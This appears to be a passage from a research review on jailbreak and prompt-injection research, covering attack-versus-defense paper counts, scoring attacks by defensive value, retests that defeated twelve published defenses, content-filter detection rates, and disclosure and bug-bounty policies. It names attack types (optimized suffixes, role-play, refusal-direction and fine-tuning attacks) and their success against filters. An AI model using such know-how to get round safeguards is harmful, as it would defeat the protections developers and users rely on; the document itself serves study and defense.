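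Zhang also reports a mean of 2.15 attacks per defense across 15 surveys from a separate group. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites ten attacks and two defenses, a ratio of 5, and another cites two attacks and ten defenses, a ratio of 0.2, the mean is 2.6, although the two surveys together cite 12 of each. Adding up the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys instead gives 627 attacks and 374 defenses, or 1.68 to 1. Including a sixteenth survey, which cites 14 attacks and 68 defenses but has no ratio in Zhang's table, lowers the combined figure to 1.45 to 1.

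The ratio of attacks to defenses is hard to establish for jailbreaks in particular. Two 2026 surveys of jailbreaking cover much the same subject, but one cites 25 attacks and 31 defenses, while the other cites 41 attacks and 8 defenses. A review of jailbreak filters and similar safeguards cites 35 attacks and 58 defenses. Huang and colleagues' online list of papers on harmful fine-tuning has roughly three defenses for every attack. Each ratio depends partly on what the compiler set out to collect.

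### Where and when the papers appeared

Zhang's 16 reviews show a clear difference between research communities:

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI conferences and journals | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and everything else (by subtraction) | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |

The four leading security conferences publish between 1.95 and 3.50 attack papers per defense paper. At four general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), defense papers slightly outnumber attack papers. Attack papers are more common at computer vision conferences, with 4.64 per defense paper at CVPR and 17 at ECCV, although the ECCV figure may come from only 17 attack papers and one defense paper. Zhang takes this pattern as a sign that each community's publishing norms affect the balance. But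 researchers also choose where to submit, so security conferences may receive more attack papers in the first place.

Attack and defense papers appeared in similar numbers each year until about 2015. Attack papers began to outnumber defense papers around 2016, and the gap was largest in 2021. Both counts fall after 2022. Zhang attributes this to citation lag, since a review takes time to write and publish and so misses recent papers. This is a serious limitation for studying jailbreaks, because the data are thinnest for the years after GCG, when defenders could have responded to it.

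Unpublished work creates a different bias. Companies have good reasons to protect their models but few to describe how they do it. Zhang mentions a review of model theft whose authors knew of no industry defenses against several types of attack, but companies may just have kept their defenses private. Attackers outside the companies usually want to publish. Defenses could therefore look scarce in the literature even if companies were using many of them.

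### Why researchers might prefer attacks

Zhang's explanation is that academic incentives favor attacks. A researcher can publish an attack after showing that one version of one model fails under favorable conditions. A defense has to work across models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much slower or less useful. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on adversarial examples, describes the same double standard: a new defense has to resist future attacks as well, or at least be "too complicated for a reviewer to identify flaws", whereas attack papers often need only a vague account of how anyone would use the attack in practice.

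Other incentives also favor attack research over defense research. Each new model gives attackers a new target. Researchers lose much of the credit for a defense if someone breaks it, but an attack paper can keep its reputation after a company fixes the flaw. Defenses can also cost more. A university team can show in a laboratory that a chip leaks information about the model running on it, while fixing the leak may require the manufacturer to redesign the chip.

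This explanation is plausible, but Zhang counted papers and did not measure incentives. A direct test might compare how often conferences accept attack and defense submissions of similar quality. The explanation also rests partly on defense being harder, which doesn't fit easily with the near balance at AI conferences, because defense is equally hard wherever the paper appears.

One of the two objections Zhang answers is that researchers need to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field should produce more attacks. Zhang accepts this for new topics, and adds that attack research has sometimes shown a threat to be weaker than people thought. But Zhang argues that in areas such as adversarial examples, researchers have been cataloging attacks for years, and the gap between attacks and defenses grew when it should have been closing. The growing gap is weaker evidence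 than it seems, because it can result from growth in the whole field. If a field grows from 20 attacks and 16 defenses a year to 100 and 80, the gap rises from 4 to 20 while the ratio stays the same.

The other objection is that plenty of defenses exist, but it is hard to get companies to use them. Zhang concedes that this may be right in some areas, but replies that other defenders can't learn from or check engineering that is kept private. The objection is somewhat persuasive for jailbreaks, because none of the three teams that published defenses against refusal-direction attacks reported that a developer had adopted one. A fourth such paper would improve Zhang's ratio, but it wouldn't protect anyone unless a developer used the defense.

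### New weaknesses and small gains

Counting attack papers also treats them all alike, although some teach defenders far more than others. Javier Rando, a security researcher then at ETH Zurich, complains in the essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) that jailbreaks have become a new "ImageNet competition", a reference to the contest where teams competed for higher accuracy on the same images. The essay distinguishes attacks that reveal a new weakness from attacks that exploit a known one slightly better. Rando puts GCG in the first group because its suffixes unexpectedly worked on other models. A paper that finds another fictional scenario for harmful requests and raises the success rate by 5% belongs in the second.

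Rando thinks a major conference should accept a jailbreak paper only if it breaks something claimed to be robust, or examines a new kind of system, such as a model that acts on its own. Showing that a small change gets around a patch adds little, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Rando's examples of worthwhile recent discoveries include attacks on a model's internal activations, so the refusal-direction paper would probably qualify.

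*Do not write that jailbreak paper* compares jailbreaks with the buffer overflow, a software flaw in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold and overwrites the memory after it. After a well-known article explained how to exploit the flaw, the influential academic work either exploited it in a fundamentally different way or protected programs against it. Academics did not write hundreds of papers on minor variants. Rando adds that researchers still test models with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors, which suggests that the successors have done little for defense. Researchers may also keep using the original out of habit, since a familiar attack makes results easier to compare.

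Other evidence supports the complaint. Iyer and colleagues found that researchers often rediscover attacks with slight variations and give them new names. Many later transfer attacks on images had likewise added little to an early one.

The best reply is that a variant that teaches researchers nothing new may still be a useful example for training a filter. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this by training a guard model, which screens text for another model, on a few examples of each new jailbreak. Attacks then succeeded much less often, including attacks unlike the examples, and the system refused only modestly more harmless requests. But the results depended on "jailbreak proliferation", in which software generates many similar prompts from each example. A defender who can do this needs to see the first attack of a given type but can generate the variants without waiting for anyone to publish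 them. The experiment therefore supports collecting variants more than writing a paper about each one.

In a later version of the essay, Rando responds to colleagues. Some had argued that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks these people could often make more of a difference on other problems. Colleagues also pointed out that AI systems have become harder to break in practice. Rando accepts this, and credits most of the improvement to closed systems with many components, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to see what has improved.

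Rando thinks defending against the worst possible attack remains unsolved. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress was slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and that language models have made the situation worse.

### Scoring an attack by what it adds to a defense

Rando's distinction relies on judgment. Researchers can also measure how much an attack helps a defender, but they seldom do. Xu and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 assess jailbreaks by success rate alone. In July 2026, Zhou, Lu and colleagues built defenses from different sets of attacks and scored each set by how safe the defended model became (*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*).

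Dividing the credit is difficult because attacks overlap. If two attacks expose the same weakness, the second adds little once the defender has the first. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. For attack $i$ it is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq A\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

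- $A$ is the full collection of $n$ attacks, and $S$ is any set of them that leaves out attack $i$.
- $v(S)$ is the safety score of the model after the developer builds a defense using the attacks in $S$.
- The square brackets contain the improvement from adding attack $i$ to that set.
- The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the attacks in $S$ come before attack $i$.

In a hypothetical example with two attacks, a defense built from attack A alone raises the safety score by 0.4, one built from attack B alone raises it by 0.3, and one built from both raises it by 0.5.

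| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, then A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.5, the gain from using both attacks. Each is lower than the gain from that attack alone because the attacks partly overlap. Attacks can also complement each other. If each raised the score by 0.1 alone but the two together raised it by 0.5, each would have a Shapley value of 0.25.

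To get exact Shapley values for ten attacks, the developer would have to build and test a defense for each of the 1,024 sets they can form. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a small model to predict the scores of untested sets. In one experiment, they used attacks to generate safety-training data for a version of Qwen. They trained the small model on 150 sets, and its predictions accounted for about 83% of the variation in the scores of 150 others. Estimating Shapley values therefore looks practical, although they do not publish a Shapley ranking of the real attacks.

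Their comparison with success rates comes from a simpler test. For each of ten types of attack, they measured how often it worked on an undefended Llama 3 8B. They then used that type alone to write examples for the model's prompt, a method called in-context defense, and scored the defended model on separate test attacks. They give detailed results for three types:

| Type of attack | Success rate | Rank by success | Defensive value | Rank by value |
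|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix (GCG and related methods) | 62.0% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Telling the model not to refuse | 27.0% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0.0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Across all ten types, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.215. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The result suggests that an attack's success is a weak predictor of its value to a defender.

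Ten types are too few to be sure of that. A standard approximation gives this 95% interval for the correlation:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.215)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{10-3}}\right)\approx -0.50\ \text{to}\ 0.75$$

Success would be a fairly good guide to defensive value at the top of this range and misleading at the bottom. The range covers only the uncertainty from having ten types of attack, and another model or defense could give a different answer. The defensive scores for first and seventh place are also only 0.058 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and Zhou and colleagues report no margins of error, so a second run might change the order.

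The type of defense probably matters too. Role-play attacks never worked on the undefended model, so role-play examples must have helped against other attacks, perhaps by prompting the model to refuse harmful requests in general. Gibberish strings may do this poorly but still be useful in training, as GCG's suffixes were for R2D2.

In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, success rate was a poor guide for choosing two attacks but a good one for choosing four. They used in-context defense on a small Mistral model and gave 80% of the score to resisting jailbreaks and 20% to answering harmless requests. The two most successful attacks produced a score of 0.57, slightly worse than the average of 0.62 for five random pairs. The four most successful attacks scored 0.86, far above the 0.53 for random sets of four. The best set of four they found scored 0.94, and it included three of the four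 most successful attacks.

The method measures an attack's value only as an input to a particular defense, so it would miss much of what defenders learned from the refusal-direction paper, which explained how other jailbreaks work. It also doesn't measure the value of publishing the attack, since a developer can generate examples of it privately.

### Twelve defenses retested

Publishing more defenses helps only if they work against someone who is trying to defeat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) tested twelve recent defenses for language models, adapting their attacks to each defense. Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in text the model reads. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, got past all twelve. The original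 papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defenses and 100% against circuit breakers.

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defenses to cover different approaches, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and did not try to measure how much effort a real criminal would need to get past each defense. Even so, the gap between the original figures and theirs is too large to explain by the choice of defenses alone. Retests of image defenses had produced similar results since 2018.

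Nasr and colleagues blame the way researchers test their defenses. Most use a fixed list of old attack prompts, or run a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it. They call the study of language-model defenses "strictly worse" in this respect than image research was a decade earlier. Researchers largely repeated the old mistakes even though the methods, code and advice from the image retests were public. Publishing an attack evidently does not ensure that defenders will test against it properly.

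### Filters that catch published attacks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, presented in July at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They argue that earlier studies overstated the threat by attacking models on their own, whereas companies usually add filters that check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. They ran ten published attacks, including PAIR and AutoDAN but not GCG, against seven models and six filters. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter.

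"At least one" is an easy standard to meet, because one of the filters flagged almost everything. Xin and colleagues also tested the filters on 417 harmful requests without any jailbreak and 417 harmless requests on the same topics:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
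| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard's near-perfect detection of jailbreaks therefore means very little. The case for filters depends mainly on o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, which let through at most 9% of the prompts from any attack on any of the models. Its false alarms are less serious than they look, because the harmless requests, such as one about the history of bomb technology, were deliberately close to harmful ones. It would presumably flag a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary use, where most have nothing to do with such topics. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per test case, which is a lot for a service that handles millions of messages.

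The cheaper filters were less reliable. LlamaGuard had the best overall accuracy on the ordinary requests, but let through 48% of PAIR's prompts in the tests on GPT-4o. OpenAI's moderation service missed up to 81% of the prompts from an attack that disguises requests as computer code. A company would have to choose its filter carefully to get the protection the study's main finding implies. Blocking whatever any of the six filters flagged would stop nearly every attack, but it would also block every harmless request in the test.

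The two studies are compatible because they tested different attackers. Xin and colleagues used attacks as released, and most were designed to fool a model with no filter. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who adapts can learn from each response where the defense is weak. In Nasr and colleagues' retest of four filters, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth.

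The studies also used different standards. Xin and colleagues counted a technique as detectable if any one of six filters could catch it, while Nasr and colleagues asked whether a determined attacker could get past each defense. Both studies tested PromptGuard, but the results are not directly comparable because the versions were apparently different and Nasr and colleagues tested it with prompt injections.

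Persistence alone can explain part of the difference. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly notes that measured robustness depends on the attacker's budget, and concludes that current training offers "bounded rather than absolute" protection.

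Anthropic's test of its own filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), produced both findings. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that would work across many requests. Well-known universal jailbreaks were not among the successful attacks, though they still worked on models without the filters. But the testers found some other vulnerabilities, and the prototype refused too many requests to be practical. Anthropic also paid testers once they had extracted half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

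A published attack therefore helps a company block people who copy it. Nasr and colleagues themselves call filters a "useful—but limited" part of a defense, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the benefit goes to closed models, as it did with the early filters against GCG.

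## What researchers disclose, and what software security has measured

In software security, researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure. They tell the affected developer about a flaw and allow time for a fix before publishing, so the developer can prepare before anyone copies the attack. Economists have measured what happens to attacks and fixes when software flaws become public. Researchers who attack language models have adopted coordinated disclosure unevenly and have little comparable data on its effects.

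### Eighty papers on language-model security

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking or defending language models. Of these, 41 (51%) did not discuss ethics, and none reported coordinated disclosure. No usable code was available for 36% of the papers because there was no link, the link was broken or the repository was empty.

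Lent and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, for "security" combined with terms for particular types of attack. They selected 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and added 20 from 2024. To check coverage, they used citation data to identify about 200 security papers at the main ACL conferences. Their sample of 80 included 70 of these, or roughly 35%.

Lent and colleagues' sample covers jailbreaks much less well. The search terms were for adversarial inputs, backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) and the reconstruction of private data. Many of the papers study attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, older models that mostly classify text, or on small models that the researchers trained themselves, so there may have been nobody to warn. But the papers on newer closed models, including OpenAI's, don't report whether the company was told either. Lent and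 colleagues also left out preprints, naming the GCG paper as an example. The GCG team did warn four companies, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their fine-tuning attack, so at least two prominent jailbreak teams did better than the sample suggests. Some researchers in the sample may also have warned a company without mentioning it in the paper.

Lent and colleagues recommend contacting affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication and reporting this in the paper. For an open-weight model, they suggest trying to alert its developer or the website that hosts it. They also want researchers to release working code "when appropriate", because overworked defenders may not have time to rebuild an attack, while attackers will find it. They say researchers who think their code is too dangerous to release should explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

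They acknowledge that disclosure practices from software security fit language models imperfectly. A company may have to retrain a model at great expense to remove a weakness, and an open-weight model may have no active maintainer. Researchers who test dozens of models would need to correspond with dozens of developers. Sixty to 90 days is probably enough for a company to block particular prompts or update a filter, but it may be far too short for a deeper fix, since Llama 3 was still vulnerable to GCG about nine months after Meta learned of the attack.

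### Attack tools and withheld prompts

Researchers who build AI agents that break into computers face a harder choice, because criminals could use the agent itself. Happe and Cito (2025) audited this research in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, whose 2026 revision covers 54 papers. In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that others could misuse their work, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or giving defenders specific advice. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers had protected their own experiments from accidents.

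Twenty-one of the 54 teams released their code, four withheld or restricted it for security reasons, and another 23 didn't say whether their agent is available. Teams that released code or attack prompts were more likely to acknowledge the risk of misuse (70%, compared with 44% of the rest), so not mentioning availability isn't a sign of caution.

Nine of the teams bypassed a model's safeguards to make their agent work, and none reported telling the company behind the model. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a routine by-product. The practice goes back to the two early papers, one of them their own, from which they traced part of their sample. The only team that found new conventional software flaws reported them to the vendors. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that researchers think disclosure is for software flaws and not for jailbreaks.

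Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *ADVERSA* and published the evaluation framework, but provides the successful prompts only on request, because their exact wording could help attackers more than it helps research. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the companies, reasoning that the prompts used well-known approaches, such as presenting a request as academic work, and revealed no new technical flaw.

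Withholding the prompts but releasing the framework makes sense if defenders mainly need to run new tests. The decision not to notify the companies is harder to justify, because they could have checked their filters against the exact prompts if they had received them privately, and attackers would have gained nothing.

### What conferences require

Conferences can make disclosure less dependent on each researcher's judgment. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences:

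| Conference | Separate ethics section | Analysis of harms and benefits | Steps to reduce harm | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
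| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

"Conditional" means that the rule applies only in some cases or that the conference merely encourages the practice. All six conferences can reject a paper that handles ethics badly, although EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. USENIX Security requires the most: authors must describe how they reduced each harm or list the risks that remain, and explain why they went ahead.

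The disclosure rules apply to vulnerabilities, so how they affect this field depends on whether a jailbreak counts as one. Happe and Cito want researchers to report bypassed safeguards to the model's developer as well. They doubt that the current rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a harm without reducing it. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began asking for broader impact statements. Happe and Cito cite an audit of those statements as evidence that a norm alone does not make researchers deal with harm.

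Conference rules also take effect late because researchers in this field post preprints first. Four teams posted defenses against GCG within ten weeks of its preprint, so the attack was widely known before a conference could have enforced any rule about it.

### When publication should favor defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their 2020 paper partly in response to AI researchers who borrowed arguments for openness from software security. They agree that those arguments often work for software. Vendors can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates, or takes effect at once if the flaw is in a website. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws themselves, so publication helps them less.

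Other fields lack these advantages. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped more countries build nuclear weapons, but it would not have helped anyone build bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases". They were thinking mainly of AI used against people. In one case they discuss, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices, which no software patch can fix. Jailbreaks exploit computer systems, so the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them.

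Their reasoning does apply, however. In their framework, publication helps defenders most when they can use the knowledge and didn't already have it, and when an effective fix exists and is easy to distribute. It helps attackers least when they would soon have found the flaw themselves or couldn't use it.

The developer of a closed model can use knowledge of a white-box jailbreak because it has the weights, the staff and the records of what users send. It can run the attack privately and look for signs of it in real traffic. A private warning would give the developer the same knowledge, but publication also lets outsiders work on the problem. They can't repair a closed model, but they can develop methods that its owner might adopt. With an open-weight model, outsiders can test a defense on the model itself, as Qi, Wei and colleagues did when they found that two tamper-resistance methods were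 weaker than reported. Many businesses that run open-weight models have no safety researchers and would depend on others to turn a paper into something they could install.

**Does a fix exist, and does it spread?** For closed models, partial fixes exist and spread immediately, though a new filter may miss the next version of the attack. For open-weight models, this depends on who runs the model. A business whose chatbot uses one can add a filter against hostile customers, much as it would install a software patch. An attacker who runs the model won't install a fix, so the defense would have to be in the weights before release, and such defenses have mostly failed outside tests.

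**Would attackers have found these methods anyway?** Few people attacking closed models could have developed a gradient-based search like GCG, but they had little need for one because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating. Hobbyists were already removing refusals from open-weight models by fine-tuning, so the academic papers on fine-tuning attacks probably taught them little. Publishing the refusal direction is harder to defend on these grounds, because most of the people who later used the packaged tool probably could not have developed the method themselves.

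The framework therefore supports publishing attacks on closed models, particularly after a private warning, more strongly than publishing attacks that require a copy of the weights. Publishing the second kind has to be justified mainly by what it teaches people about whether to release a model and how to build the next one. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only the effects on security, so a decision about whether to publish would also have to weigh the general scientific value of openness.

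### How disclosure affects patches and attacks

Pressure on vendors to release patches is one of the best-supported benefits of disclosing software flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates disclosure, and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. It found that vendors who had not yet patched a flaw were nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment once the flaw was public. This supports giving vendors a firm deadline, since a private warning with no publication date puts less pressure on them.

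The effect on attackers is harder to measure. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots (decoy computers that no legitimate user has reason to contact) to count attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. The counts covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They recorded attacks on only 44 of the flaws.

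Some of the flaws were still secret during part of the study, which provided a comparison group. For each pair of consecutive periods, Arora and colleagues calculated:

$$\text{effect}=\big(P_t-P_{t-1}\big)-\big(S_t-S_{t-1}\big)$$

$P_t$ is the average number of daily attacks per host on published but unpatched flaws in period $t$, and $S_t$ is the same average for secret flaws, the comparison group. Between the first two periods, attacks on published flaws rose from 0.22 to 0.53 a day, while attacks on secret flaws fell from 2.38 to 0.11. The estimated effect is 2.58 after rounding, but most of it comes from the fall in attacks on secret flaws.

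The average estimate over all eight pairs is 0.74 extra attacks a day, but it appears to depend on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, and the calculation treats this fall as a rise. Correcting the sign reduces the average to about 0.25, which is smaller than its standard error. It also removes almost all of the estimated reduction of 0.48 attacks a day from patching a known flaw. A separate regression that tracks each flaw over time suggests that publication adds about 0.11 attacks a day. The study therefore provides some evidence that disclosure increases attacks, but much weaker evidence than the 0.74 estimate implies.

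It also found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches help attackers work out how to exploit a flaw. An update to a closed model should reveal less, because outsiders can't compare the old weights with the new ones.

In a much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared full disclosure, in which the discoverer tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which vendors hear first. They found that full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more targets but did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders.

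In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, an article for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) summarized research based on 2.4 billion alerts at 960 firms. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner than attacks on flaws with limited disclosure. They infer that defenders responded faster, leaving attackers with less to gain. If so, full disclosure brings attacks forward without necessarily increasing the overall harm, and they do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. But discoverers chose how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways.

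Releasing working attack code looks more harmful. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, by the research firm Cyentia with the security company Kenna Security, covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and uses data from nearly 500 organizations. Cyentia found that when attack code came out before the patch, exploitation began an average of 98 days earlier. Organizations also took about 10 days longer to fix these flaws, and tools for detecting the attacks arrived later. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much activity as those without.

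The 15-fold difference probably exaggerates the effect of the code, because people are more likely to write code for flaws that are worth attacking. The slower fixes are more informative, because advocates of early release expect faster ones. They also count against the common practice in jailbreak research of releasing code with the paper, often before anyone has a fix. Lent and colleagues' recommendation avoids part of this problem by combining code release with advance notice.

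IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) reports that the average time to exploitation has fallen to minus one day, based on Qualys's data from more than 10,000 organizations. Attackers must be exploiting some flaws before anyone discloses them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, secrecy protects less when attackers already have the knowledge. But Qualys sells software for managing such flaws, and the average can be negative even if attackers learn of most flaws from public sources.

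### Repeating these studies for jailbreaks

Researchers could adapt the study of vendors' patching speed fairly easily for closed models. They would run a fixed set of published jailbreaks on each model every week and record when each jailbreak stopped working. They would also need a similar set that nobody had published or shared with the companies, to play the same role as the secret flaws in the honeypot study.

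Suppose the published prompts work 60% of the time at first and 10% after three months, while the unpublished ones fall from 60% to 40%. The model has become more resistant in general, which accounts for 20 points of the published prompts' 50-point drop. The other 30 points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of publication on those prompts. If the unpublished prompts fell just as far, either publication made no measurable difference or the company used the published prompts to fix the underlying weakness. Testing several types of unpublished prompts, including some unlike anything published, would help to distinguish these explanations.

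Shen and colleagues found that community jailbreaks had largely stopped working on GPT-3.5 by November 2023, but they had no unpublished jailbreaks for comparison. Researchers would have to start a study with that comparison before an attack was published, because companies retire old versions of their models. They would also have to test the unpublished prompts without alerting the company, which can see everything sent to its service.

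Honeypots would be harder to adapt. A researcher could put a decoy chatbot online and watch for known jailbreaks, and GCG's gibberish suffixes would be easy to recognize. But software attackers automatically scan the internet for any vulnerable machine, whereas someone who wants harmful text has little reason to try an unknown chatbot. The decoy might attract so few attackers that an absence of GCG suffixes would not show whether attackers use them elsewhere.

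AI companies' records of users' messages would be a better equivalent of Mitra and Ransbotham's 2.4 billion alerts. A company could search them for a published attack and count how often it was used each week before and after publication. No dataset of such counts is public, but if several companies released only their totals, outsiders could compare attacks that came with a private warning to attacks that did not, or attacks with public code to attacks described only in a paper.

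Basic dates are also missing. These comparisons require knowing when someone warned the company, when the paper and code came out, and when the company changed the model. Authors could supply all but the last in a sentence or two, but none of the 80 papers Lent and colleagues read mentions a warning. A comparison based on code release would also be small, because few jailbreaks lack public code.

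For open-weight models, much of the evidence doesn't exist. Researchers could compare how many altered models people upload before and after a paper or tool comes out, but this would show only how publication affects the supply of these models. Mitra and Ransbotham could measure attacks on real firms, but no comparable record of harm exists for models that people run privately.

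## Company policies on reporting and publishing attacks

Many companies have a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders should report flaws. Researchers can use this policy to warn a company about an attack before publishing it. Some companies also run a bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws within its stated scope. The terms of these policies and bounties matter for defense research because they affect who learns of an attack and whether its discoverer can publish it.

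### What 264 vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies whose products depend heavily on AI. The companies came from product lists kept by the market-research firm Gartner. Ninety-six of them (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, not even an email address, although the researchers may have missed a few channels. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that build models, about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% had no reporting channel.

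Of 264 vendors, just 11 mention jailbreaks in their policies, and only three (about 1% of all vendors) accept reports of them. The other 253 may still act on jailbreak reports, because companies sometimes act on reports that their policies don't cover. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection, although its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

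Piao and colleagues counted how often vendors accepted or excluded each type of problem:

| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
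| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These numbers are small, and some of the study's totals don't agree. Piao and colleagues list 46 vendors that address AI vulnerabilities constructively and seven that refuse reports about them, a total of 53, but count only 48 that mention AI at all. Still, the broad pattern is clear enough, with vendors most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten customers' data or the vendors' own technology.

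Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because they usually affect only the user's own conversation. It also says that fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI has argued that developers can't fix such problems directly.

These reasons challenge the usual case for publishing, because these companies don't learn how to fix the underlying weakness by seeing one more jailbreak. Cost is presumably a factor too. If jailbreaks are easy to find, a company that paid for every one would spend a lot on reports and learn little from them.

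### Did research change the policies?

Piao and colleagues also traced how the policies changed. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI, they collected old versions from the Internet Archive and the change logs of bug bounty platforms, and used software to find the changed passages. For two vendors without archived pages, they relied on public announcements. They found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between December 2018 and August 2025.

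The earliest change came from the travel site Tripadvisor, which excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Changes stayed rare until 2023, when seven companies revised their AI terms. At least 20 did so in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. About 38% of the changes defined what a company would accept, but another 19% defined what it wouldn't, so more changes don't always mean more openness.

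The researchers compared this history with papers from four security conferences and with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from news reports. They concluded that vendors clarified their rules after research and incidents had already appeared. For example, the first academic paper on model extraction came out in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known after ChatGPT's release.

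This order of events does not show that research caused the changes. The order is partly inevitable, since a company can't list an attack by name until somebody has described it. Companies also began writing rules about model extraction and chatbot jailbreaks at around the same time, although model extraction had been public for seven years and chatbot jailbreaks for only months. If papers had been the main cause, model extraction should have entered the policies much earlier. The timing fits better with the arrival of popular chatbots, which gave companies a reason to write rules about AI and gave outsiders something to attack.

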